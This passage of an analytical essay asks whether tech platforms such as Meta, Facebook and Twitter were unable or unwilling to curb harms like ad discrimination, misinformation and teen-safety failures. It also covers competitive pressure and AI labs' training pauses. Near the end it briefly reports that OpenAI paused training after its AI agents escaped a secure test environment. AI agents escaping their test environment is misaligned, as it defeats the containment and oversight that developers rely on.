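The timing is the weak part of this case. YouTube had already faced an advertiser boycott in 2017 and years of press criticism, and no single event in January 2019 gave it a sudden financial reason to act against conspiracy videos. The change is good evidence that YouTube could reduce these recommendations, but much weaker evidence that money was why it hadn't done so before.

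### Housing ads and a tool Meta had to build

In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused Meta of using algorithms that decided who saw housing ads partly by race and sex. Meta settled at once, paying a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but trivial for the company, and agreeing to build a system to reduce the skew by the end of the year. The threat of a court fight with the government was presumably a much larger incentive than the penalty.

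Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but 65 percent of the views, the system adjusts Meta's bids in later ad auctions so that more men see the ad. In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year, which covered most housing ads. The difference between the two groups had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of those ads when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The settlement provided for an outside reviewer to verify compliance.

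Meta didn't have this tool when it settled, so it may have been unable to meet the targets in June 2022, but it built the tool in about six months. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had demonstrated the skew publicly in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), and Meta could have started work then. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann later tested the system with real ads in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). It reduced the skew but raised what advertisers paid for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. An investigator who measured only the skew would miss these effects, which burdened advertisers and home seekers but not Meta.

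### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Facebook prepared "break glass" measures for the 2020 US election, to use if misinformation or violence got out of hand. In the days after the vote, it gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, according to the New York Times article by Roose and colleagues. Mainstream outlets became more prominent in the feed. Some employees asked to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, said there had never been a plan to make the measures permanent.

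Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in a letter to *Science* titled *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, counted 63 emergency measures and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by roughly a quarter among users of the ordinary feed. The fall came soon after the measures began, and Facebook already had the tools. But there was no comparison country, and the supply of political news also changes after an election, so the measures may not account for all of the fall. We also can't tell from it what Facebook would have given up by keeping the measures.

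In the letter, Bagchi and colleagues mainly criticized the chronological-feed experiment by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, which ran during the same months. They argued that the emergency measures had left unusually little misinformation in the ordinary feed, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm limits misinformation better than a chronological feed does. Guess and colleagues stood by their results as a comparison of the two feeds during the study period, and random assignment does make that comparison valid. But if the measures had a large effect, the experiment is weak evidence about what a chronological feed would have done in 2018 or 2019, and an owner shouldn't rely on it to show that switching off the ranking would have been useless then.

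### When pressure changes nothing

If a harm continues after a new penalty, the owner may be unable to stop it, or the penalty may be too small. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. That was about 0.2 percent of the roughly $342 million a year that Meta had earned there, before the new rules, from ads that broke its policies on false advertising or banned products. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry had found a "major systematic oversight" in how Facebook disclosed who paid for ads. In August, the Taipei Times reported that Taipei's government had notified Meta of 1,763 infractions in less than a month. The fines may have been too small to change what Meta did, but someone who looked only at the fines and the remaining ads might conclude that Meta had responded to pressure and failed.

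The threatened fines were far larger, and they prompted Meta to verify advertisers. Low actual fines could mean that Meta mostly complied or that Taiwan rarely enforced the law. Some evidence suggests lax enforcement. Taiwan News reported in 2025 that the ministry had not yet penalized Meta, although Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter and police described an "endless loop" of finding ads and requesting their removal. To apply the test, an investigator therefore needs to know what penalty managers expected at the time, which may differ from both the legal maximum and the amount the company eventually paid.

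The European Union may soon provide a better test. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, and that the risk had stayed "largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in a year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

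If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. That exceeds the $9.9 billion that universal verification might have cost in its first year, though Meta would pay the fine once, while verification would reduce its revenue every year. If Meta expected repeated fines of that size, spent heavily on verification and the other remedies, and still failed to reduce scam ads in random samples, the case that it cannot control them would be much stronger.

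## Examining attempts that failed

The harder a platform owner tried to fix a harm, the more strongly a failed fix suggests that the owner could not control it. Suppose that serious attempts to reduce controllable harms succeed 70 percent of the time, half-hearted ones succeed 10 percent of the time, and no attempt succeeds against an uncontrollable harm. An investigator who starts at even odds should put the probability that a harm is uncontrollable at 77 percent after a serious attempt fails, but at only 53 percent after a half-hearted one does. More failures strengthen the case if the owner tried something different each time, since ten filters that look for the same keywords may all fail for the same reason.

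### What makes an attempt serious

Money and staff are the easiest things to check, but whether they were enough depends on the size of the problem. Five engineers may be plenty to fix a bug in one product but far too few to deal with hate speech in forty languages. The team also needs the authority to make changes that hurt the company's business. The Meta team that vetted advertisers in early 2025 had staff, but if it really worked under a tight limit on lost revenue, it had little authority.

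An attempt also has to last long enough to work. Meta abandoned its crackdown on scam ads from China while it was still succeeding, so the crackdown does not count as a failed attempt.

It is harder to judge whether the owner wanted the attempt to succeed. One clue is how the company measured the result. TikTok, for example, reportedly judged its 60-minute prompt by public trust, not screen time. Another clue is what the company would have gained if the fix had worked. A company that fails to stop something embarrassing and unprofitable is more likely to be truly unable to stop it than one that fails to stop something it earns money from.

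Finally, the investigator should ask whether the owner refused to take a blunter measure, such as switching a feature off, blocking a whole category of posts or leaving a market. If that measure would have cost more than the limit, the harm was out of reach because of cost, not uncontrollable. Companies that call a harm impossible to stop often mean that they can't stop it while keeping the feature. The same tests apply when AI developers fail to correct a model's behavior.

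### A fault that Facebook's engineers could not find

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). Facebook was supposed to demote posts from accounts that its outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. Instead, views of these posts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. During this period, the feed also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

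According to the internal report, the fault exposed as many as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". TechHQ reported that Joe Osborne, the Meta spokesman, said this "vastly overstated" the problem. He said the bug affected only a very small number of views because most posts are not eligible for demotion. Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 views passed through the faulty system, and 10 of those 500 would normally have been of posts Facebook wanted to demote. A 30 percent increase in those 10 would add three bad views per 1,000, even though the fault affected half of all views.

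Facebook seems to have tried seriously to fix the fault. The company classed it as a level-one "site event", one step below its most severe emergencies. It had also touted demotion for years as a way to improve the feed, so the failure was embarrassing. The engineers had about five months, and for most of that time they apparently did not know what was wrong.

The bug did not affect Facebook's ability to delete posts. Until its engineers found the cause, the company could still have suspended repeat offenders or removed posts that fact-checkers had rated false. That would have gone beyond its own rules and probably drawn accusations of censorship, and The Verge does not report whether anyone suggested it.

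Facebook was unable to restore demotion by the end of 2021 but had done so by the end of March 2022, so the verdict depends on which deadline is used. Carpenter (2022) drew a much broader conclusion in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, but Osborne said the cause was an ordinary software bug. The episode is better evidence for the narrower worry that a company can spend months not knowing why one of its controls has stopped working.

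It is also unclear how typical the episode was. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, and the public learned of it only because someone leaked the report. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a system this large and asked how outsiders would ever know about them.

### Altered copies of the Christchurch video

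On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. The video drew fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it, according to Rosen (2019) in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. By then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, according to *Update on New Zealand*, by its deputy general counsel (Sonderby, 2019). It blocked more than 1.2 million of them, or about 80 percent, at upload, before anyone could watch them on Facebook, and took down roughly 300,000 after people had posted them. The share of all copies that it blocked at upload was lower, because the 80 percent figure leaves out copies Facebook never found.

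Facebook's software catches copies of a known video by computing its digital fingerprint and comparing new uploads with it. This had worked well against terrorist groups' official propaganda, which news organizations and ordinary users seldom rebroadcast. But some users edited the Christchurch video to avoid detection, others filmed it on their television or recorded it from their computer screen, and websites recut it to attract visitors. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It added an experimental tool that matched the soundtrack, which could catch copies whose picture had changed too much for the fingerprint to match.

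By most of the tests, this was a serious attempt. Facebook banned every copy of the video, including excerpts in news reports, and had about 15,000 content reviewers. It had far more to lose from the video than to gain. But it lacked time, since a company can't develop much that is new in one day.

A rule, rather than a technical limit, caused part of the slow start. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook reviewed recently live videos faster only if someone reported them for suicide. This report gave a different reason, so it went through other procedures. Facebook could have written the rule more broadly before the attack, and Rosen said afterward that the company was reconsidering it. Nobody knows whether a faster review would have prevented the first copy.

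Critics proposed blunter measures. RNZ (2019) reported that when journalists asked Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, whether Facebook should stop live-streaming, she wanted to discuss it with the company. Others suggested a short delay like the one some television stations use. Rosen replied that a delay would not help because there are millions of broadcasts a day, and that it would slow down users' reports. He is probably right that a delay alone would not help, since it is useful only if somebody checks the video in the meantime.

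Neither measure would have stopped the copies, because people uploaded those as ordinary videos. To stop them, Facebook would have had to pause video uploads, an option Rosen does not discuss. Even if Facebook had lost all its revenue during a one-day pause, it would have lost less than 0.3 percent of a year's revenue. Some copies would have returned when uploads resumed, though Facebook could have used the day to fingerprint versions circulating elsewhere. The strongest defensible claim is therefore that Facebook could not have both blocked nearly every copy that day and kept letting people post videos. If the standard were blocking three-quarters of the copies, Facebook could have met it without a pause, at least for the copies it found.

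### Personal data that Facebook could not trace

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote in an internal document that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. As a result, it could not confidently promise a regulator that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose. In the document, which Vice's technology site Motherboard obtained, the engineers compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could put the ink back in the bottle.

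European law requires such promises. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has required companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. People once gave Facebook phone numbers to secure their accounts, and Facebook also used the numbers for friend suggestions and advertising. It eventually stopped after journalists and academics caught it. Facebook could therefore end a use of data that it knew about, but the engineers said it could not guarantee that no other such use existed.

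Facebook replied that the document left out its "extensive processes and controls" and did not show that the company was breaking the law. But two employees it made available to Motherboard acknowledged that the company did not have technical control over every piece of data. They described one partial control, a flag that stays attached to data when a user has opted out of its use in advertising.

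The admission deserves considerable weight because the engineers wrote it for colleagues, not for a court. But they were also calling for a change in how Facebook handled data, and people who want a large investment have a reason to describe the problem vividly. A former employee who reviewed the document thought the cost of a repair gave Facebook legal cover, because the company could plausibly say it did not know what data it had and so keep all of it.

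Facebook planned one partial remedy, a product known internally as Basic Ads, which would let users opt out of having almost all of their data used for advertising. The engineers wanted it ready for Europe by January 2022, but Facebook had not launched it when Motherboard published its article that spring. One missed deadline is weak evidence of what the company could have done with more time. Facebook could also have collected much less data or stopped using it to target ads, but that would have threatened its main source of income. If no cheaper remedy existed, this case belongs in the row for harms that were too costly to remedy.

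Facebook may also have chosen this inability, since its engineers wrote that "we've built systems with open borders". By 2021 the European law had been in force for three years, so Facebook had been on notice for some time. But the quoted passages do not show that managers rejected an earlier proposal to track the data. To show that, the investigator would need records from when Facebook was designing these systems.

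### Too few Burmese speakers in Myanmar

Facebook's record in Myanmar is a clearer candidate for chosen inability, because the company lacked something as ordinary as enough reviewers who spoke Burmese. Users there spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, for years before the army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh in 2017. Researchers and activists had been warning the company about hate speech in Myanmar since 2013. Yet in early 2015, according to an investigation Reuters published in August 2018, only two of the people reviewing problematic posts could speak Burmese.

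Two people could not have moderated a country of some 50 million, so Facebook was unable to review most Burmese posts in 2015. But it could have hired more reviewers. By mid-2018 it had about 60, mostly through a contractor, and was planning for 100. If each reviewer had cost $50,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, 100 would have cost $5 million, or about 0.03 percent of Facebook's 2015 revenue. That is far below every cost limit considered so far. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had been too slow to act.

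Moving the test's starting date back to 2013 therefore changes the result for reviewing posts. It is less certain that the extra reviewers would have halved the hate speech, because much Burmese text used a nonstandard encoding that Facebook's software had trouble reading, and members of the military ran covert accounts to spread propaganda. Whether better moderation would have prevented any of the violence cannot be determined from the staffing figures.

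As with the hypothetical video company's Portuguese scams, the failure is better evidence about the owner's earlier spending than about what a company can control when it tries hard.

### Facebook's vaccine policy, measured from outside

In December 2020, as the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about them and accounts that repeatedly posted such claims. In February 2021 it extended the policy to misinformation about all vaccines. *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the policy worked.

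They identified 206 public pages and groups that opposed vaccines and 110 that supported them. Using a year of posts from before mid-November 2020, they projected how many posts and how much engagement each side would have produced if earlier trends had continued. Engagement here means the total of shares, comments, likes and other reactions. They then compared the projections with what happened up to the end of February 2022. If A is the actual amount and P is the projected amount, the change on the antivaccine side relative to the provaccine side is

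(A ÷ P for antivaccine) ÷ (A ÷ P for provaccine)

A result below 1 means that antivaccine activity fell relative to provaccine activity.

| Measure | Antivaccine, actual ÷ projected | Provaccine, actual ÷ projected | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on pages | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Posts in groups | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| Engagement on pages | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Engagement in groups | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.22 |

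The number of posts fell sharply, but engagement did not clearly fall. In antivaccine groups, engagement was a third higher than the trend predicted, although the increase relative to provaccine groups could be due to chance. The estimate for antivaccine pages is very uncertain, ranging from a 72 percent fall to a 90 percent rise. The remaining posts also got worse in some ways. On antivaccine pages, for example, the odds that a post was about alleged severe reactions to the vaccines rose by 41 percent relative to the earlier trend.

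Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's architecture, the structure designed to carry information across the platform. Pages link to one another, so a reader who loses one can find another. Groups often post the same link within seconds of each other, so a copy survives if Facebook deletes one post. After removals broke up these networks, new groups appeared and reconnected them. The feed also promotes posts that attract reactions, and supporters can supply those reactions. In the researchers' simulations, the model that best matched the later data was one in which removals moved readers to the surviving pages and groups without reducing their interest.

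The architecture argument plausibly explains how users got around the policy, but it does not show that Facebook was unable to do better, despite the headline under which George Washington University announced the study, *Facebook's Design Makes It Unable to Control Misinformation* (2023). Facebook designed the architecture and could have changed it, for instance by limiting how quickly new groups could grow or by not letting reactions promote posts about vaccines. The study tested removals, not these alternatives. By the end of the period, Facebook had removed only 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages and 28 of the 92 antivaccine groups. The others may have obeyed the rules, or Facebook may have enforced the rules weakly, and an outside researcher can't tell which from the number that survived.

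The timing also makes the results harder to interpret, because the policy began just as millions of people started deciding whether to be vaccinated. That would have increased interest in the subject anyway, so engagement might have risen much more without the policy. Comparing the two sides helps only if the vaccines' arrival affected both about equally. The sample also included just eight provaccine groups.

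A later study of Twitter makes a stronger case that a platform can try and fail. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. They challenge the common assumption that moderation succeeds whenever a platform's leaders want it to. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and added a "five strikes" rule for repeat offenders in March 2021. The most prominent American vaccine skeptics then accounted for a smaller share of tweets, but other skeptical communities grew. The skeptics' combined share of the sample rose from about 25 percent to about 60 percent by the end of 2022. Their tweets also spread further, with the rate rising from one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200.

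Broniatowski and colleagues describe Twitter's effort, which lasted almost two years, as well resourced and sustained. They had predicted that it would work less well than Facebook's because any Twitter user can retweet any other without going through anything like a page or group administrator. The skeptics' share could still have risen because health agencies had less to announce once most people who wanted a vaccine had received one, but that would not explain why the skeptics' tweets spread further. The researchers say that their results are consistent with an ineffective policy but do not prove that the policy caused the increases. Twitter also had blunter options, such as restricting retweets of posts about vaccines, which would have changed the product for everyone.

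### Testing Instagram's tools for teenagers

Arturo Béjar, a former safety executive at Meta, led tests of a different set of fixes in 2025. He worked with researchers at New York University and Northeastern University and with several child-safety groups. The team started from Meta's own list of 53 safety announcements and tested 47 of the features. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) explains that the testers set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and malicious strangers, then checked whether each feature worked as Meta described and whether someone could easily get around it. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* summarizes a larger audit that followed in 2026.

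The testers rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if a user could defeat it in less than three minutes, yellow if it worked with notable limitations, and green if it worked fully. Thirty features were red, nine yellow and eight green. In one test, a message urging the recipient to commit suicide went from one teen account to another without a warning.

Meta called the findings misleading. According to Associated Press' *Instagram’s ‘Deliberate Design Choices’ Make It Unsafe for Teens Despite Meta Promises*, the company objected that the testers had judged many tools by what they wanted the tools to do, not by what Meta had promised. For instance, it said the filter for offensive words was meant only for message requests. The objection is reasonable for some of the ratings, especially the yellow ones, since the testers marked a tool down if users had to switch it on. It is weaker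 for features that had disappeared. Meta also said that teenagers in its Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. The tests can't confirm or refute that, because the testers did not measure how often real teenagers come to harm.

The tests also can't show whether a feature failed because of a hard technical problem, a small budget or a manager who didn't care. Fairplay says Meta has the technology and people to fix every problem in its report. Béjar's experience inside the company makes this credible, but nobody tested it by building the fixes.

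Some individual failures help show whether Meta could have prevented them. In March 2025, an adult could message a teenager who did not follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this by the summer, so it was able to. tech360.tv reports that Meta had blocked searches for "skinny thighs", but Reuters still found content related to anorexia by typing the phrase without the space. Matching a phrase with and without a space is not hard. Reuters also reviewed internal documents in which safety staff warned that Meta had failed to maintain its automated systems for detecting content about eating disorders and self-harm. If those systems failed for lack of maintenance, that is weak evidence that Meta was unable to detect the content.

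Other tools worked, but few people used them. According to SBS, internal documents shown to jurors gave an adoption rate of 1.8 percent for Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling. Even if the reminder had halved its users' time on Instagram, and those users had previously spent an average amount of time there, total time would have fallen by only 0.9 percent. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that Meta later turned safety features on by default in Teen Accounts. Meta controlled that default all along, so low adoption of an optional tool does not show that the company had run out of options.

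The 2026 audit covered 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and classed 51 as broken, buried in settings or missing. Meta again disputed the findings, saying they misrepresented its features or lacked evidence, according to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*. Failure on all four platforms could mean that the problem is hard for everyone, or that the companies all underinvested because they share a business model. An investigator could begin to separate these explanations by asking each company what it spent on a feature, what results it expected, and how long it had known about the defect.

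### Is good moderation impossible?

In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that some of these failures are unavoidable because nobody can moderate content well at a large scale. People whose posts a platform removes will usually object. Many decisions also depend on judgment and context, which rules for millions of posts can't take into account. When Techdirt asked a conference of moderation specialists to decide eight cases, they were not unanimous on any.

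Masnick also argues that because people upload 350 million photos to Facebook every day, a company that judged 99.9 percent of them correctly would still make 350,000 mistakes a day. A journalist could easily find some of these and ask why Facebook had missed them.

The error rate also limits how much an owner can remove without harming innocent users. Suppose one in every thousand photos breaks the rules, and software judges 99.9 percent of both good and bad photos correctly. Out of 350 million photos, it would catch 349,650 of the 350,000 bad ones, but it would also remove 349,650 good ones, so half of its removals would be mistakes. Rosen described a similar problem with live video, where reviewers might overlook a real attack if the software flagged thousands of streams of violent video games.

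But imperfect control is very different from no control. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would cut mistakes from 3.5 million a day to 350,000, though a journalist could still find plenty of examples. Masnick accepts this, and writes that he isn't arguing that companies should give up or that they can't do better. One of his readers asked whether health inspectors should stop visiting restaurants because they don't catch every problem. A commenter on the forum Tildes, in a thread also titled *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, compared moderation to courts, which make mistakes on a large scale but have ways to correct them.

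Disagreement about what to remove is also different from an inability to remove it. If half of Facebook's users want a post deleted and half want it kept, Facebook will disappoint many of them whatever it does, but it can still delete the post. Masnick's argument is strongest against the demand that a platform make no errors or satisfy everyone. It does not show that the hypothetical video company was unable to halve its scam recommendations, and a company that cites the argument in its defense should have to explain why it could not achieve that particular reduction.

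## Asking whether competition left the owner a choice

Some owners admit that they could have fixed a harm but say that they would have lost users to rivals if they had. When every company in an industry is in that position, the behavior continues across the industry even though each company could stop it on its own platform. A critic could object that the distinction between tolerated and uncontrollable behavior no longer holds in this case, because a company has little real choice if stopping the behavior would ruin it.

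### Two platforms and a law that binds both

Suppose two platforms compete for the same users. Each can exploit them by promoting enraging posts, or restrain itself by demoting those posts. The table gives invented yearly profits in billions of dollars.

| | B restrains itself | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| A exploits | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

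If B holds back, A earns 12 by exploiting and 10 by holding back. If B exploits, A earns 8 by exploiting and 6 by holding back. Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by exploiting, and B faces the same choice. So both exploit and earn 8 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A law that fines any platform $3 billion for exploiting changes the result. A would then earn $9 billion by exploiting if B held back and $5 billion if B exploited, less in each case than it would earn by holding back. Any expected fine above $2 billion would have the same effect. Both platforms hold back, so neither pays the fine, and each earns $2 billion more than it did without the law.

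The platforms might manage without a law if they compete year after year. Suppose each holds back until the other exploits, and from then on exploits forever. A platform that breaks the arrangement gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If d is the value today of a dollar of next year's profit, restraint lasts when

2 < 2d / (1 − d)

This holds if d is greater than one half. For a company that discounts future profit by 10 percent a year, d is about 0.9. But the arrangement works only if each platform can tell what the other is doing, and a rival's ranking weights are usually secret. It is also harder to maintain with ten companies than with two. An explicit agreement may break antitrust law, which restricts deals between rivals to compete less.

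Even in this example, a platform could hold back while its rival exploited, but it would lose $2 billion of its $8 billion profit. If that loss exceeds the limit on bearable cost, competitive constraint put the fix out of reach. Otherwise, the platform tolerated the harm. An owner who blames its rivals should have to estimate how much profit they would have taken.

To check whether a real company was in this position, the investigator can ask what its users would have done if they had seen fewer enraging posts. If they would have moved to a rival, competition explains the lost revenue. If they would have spent less time online instead, the company would have lost that revenue even as a monopoly, and a law binding every platform would not restore it.

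The company's attitude to regulation is another clue. Both platforms in the invented example gain from the law, so a company in their position has a reason to support such a law. A company that fights every proposed rule may dislike the details, or it may earn more from the harm than it would if every platform stopped causing it. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states fits the example better, since part of the payment depends on other large platforms adopting comparable protections. A company that feared acting alone would want a term like that, but so would one that only wanted its rivals to share its costs.

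### What Facebook gave up in 2017

Facebook's results give some idea of how much use a large platform could stand to lose. On January 31, 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it had made changes, including showing fewer viral videos, that cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. On the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Mark Zuckerberg put this at about 5 percent of all time on the platform. Spread across 1.4 billion daily users, the cut comes to about two minutes per person per day. It took place in the last quarter of 2017, before the "meaningful social interactions" change, so it is evidence of how much use Facebook lost by showing fewer viral videos, not of how much it lost through the later change.

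The changes contributed to Facebook's loss of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada, where the number had never fallen before, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. OZY's *Facebook Usage Declines While Profits Soar* (2018) reported that the share price dropped 5 percent, then recovered to finish 1.4 percent up.

Revenue for the quarter was nevertheless 47 percent higher than a year earlier. Facebook showed only 4 percent more ads, but the average price of an ad rose 43 percent. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said passive video earned less than other activities for the same amount of time. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said the effect of the shift toward social interactions on ad income was "certainly not clearly negative".

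Facebook's advertising revenue kept growing, reaching $11.8 billion in the first quarter of 2018, 50 percent more than a year before (Facebook, 2018). Facebook (2019) reported that full-year revenue rose 37 percent to $55.8 billion in 2018 and that daily users rose 9 percent. Operating profit grew more slowly, by 23 percent, because costs rose by half. Those costs included data centers, video programming and virtual reality as well as safety staff, so they don't show how much restraint cost the company.

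Cutting viral videos may have cost Facebook money even though its revenue grew in 2018. If the cut had cost 5 percent of that year's revenue, growth without it would have been about 45 percent instead of 37, and Facebook would have looked like a thriving business either way. Facebook could still have borne a loss of that size, because it kept 45 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit. This is good evidence against the claim that rivals would have ruined Facebook for any restraint at all. It is weaker evidence about harder cases, because Facebook gave up some of its least profitable use and expected the business to benefit in the long run.

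### Whether investors could have overruled Zuckerberg

A chief executive who wanted to give up more might fear that shareholders would replace him. Zuckerberg had unusually little to fear, because Facebook has two classes of shares and his carry extra votes. The campaign group SumOfUs complained in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2018) that his voting power vastly exceeded his economic stake. He holds 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the company, according to a more recent shareholder proposal, PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Outside investors' proposals failed again in 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026).

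Meta's management defends the arrangement by saying it allows a long-term focus, according to the shareholder-research firm Boardroom Alpha. A company that makes this argument can't easily claim that impatient investors left it no choice.

Investors could still sell their shares. A low share price would have hurt Facebook's employees, who received about $4.2 billion of their pay in stock in 2018, and made recruiting harder. Zuckerberg's votes also would not have protected him if users and advertisers had left for another platform. His control therefore weakens the claim that investors left him no choice, but not the claim that competitors did.

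### How rivals changed the product

Competitors clearly influenced what Facebook built. On the same call, Zuckerberg described the growth of Stories, a format for sharing several quick clips, as an industry-wide shift that would affect the company's products. TikTok probably had a larger effect. Instagram introduced Reels and YouTube introduced Shorts in 2020, after TikTok had popularized an endless feed of short videos.

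Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2017 partly because people watched them passively. Less than three years later, its sister app was promoting another format that people tend to watch passively. TikTok was not yet a major rival in the United States when Facebook made the cut, so although Facebook did well in 2018, a similar cut might have hurt it more in 2020. The timing alone doesn't show whether the sister app was responding to TikTok or to a change in what users wanted, though a platform that ignored either would probably have lost viewers.

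Competition for teenagers may have forced Instagram to offer short videos through Reels, but it doesn't follow that Instagram also had to recommend those teenagers to suspicious adults. The investigator should estimate separately how much business the platform would have lost to rivals by fixing each harmful feature. For scam ads, the loss was probably small, because a fraudster who moves to another platform takes his advertising budget, but users don't follow him to see his ads. Competition is therefore a poor explanation for Meta's decision to end its crackdown on Chinese scams.

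### A training delay at Anthropic

AI companies now make the competitive argument openly. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

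Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. If so, the company lost little by the delay. Its rivals have had only days to respond, so nobody can yet measure the commercial loss.

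OpenAI has also paused training. A headline listed alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported a second pause in September, after the company's AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A pause like this is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because continuing after an escape also carries risks.

Anthropic is willing to act alone only up to a point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation that would, among other things, make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment. Lifland's group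 estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. Lifland disputes that a pause is infeasible and would begin one now while negotiating with China.

In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) separated a step that Anthropic would take alone, giving outside evaluators the access employees have, from limits on the pace of progress, which he thought companies had to agree on. Coordination would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The law in the two-platform example works for the same reason. The evaluators would also help with the problem of secret conduct, since they could check whether each company was keeping its commitments.

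Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a reason other than profit for not stopping alone. If Anthropic believes a good outcome is 80 percent likely if it builds advanced AI and 60 percent likely if a rival does, it would expect its own withdrawal to make a good outcome less likely. A platform could similarly argue that people who want enraging videos would find them on a less careful site. This may be true, but a company has a motive to think its rivals reckless, so the investigator should look for independent evidence about them.

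Amodei also argues that restraint can attract business, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the two-platform example, suppose a good reputation raised the profit of a platform that held back alone from 6 to 9. It would then hold back even if its rival exploited, because it would earn only 8 by exploiting too. The rival would still exploit, because it would earn 12 that way and only 10 by holding back. Reputation could therefore make one company careful without stopping the harm at the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in, and that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also encourages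 everyone else to go faster.

### The lawsuit over an alleged agreement

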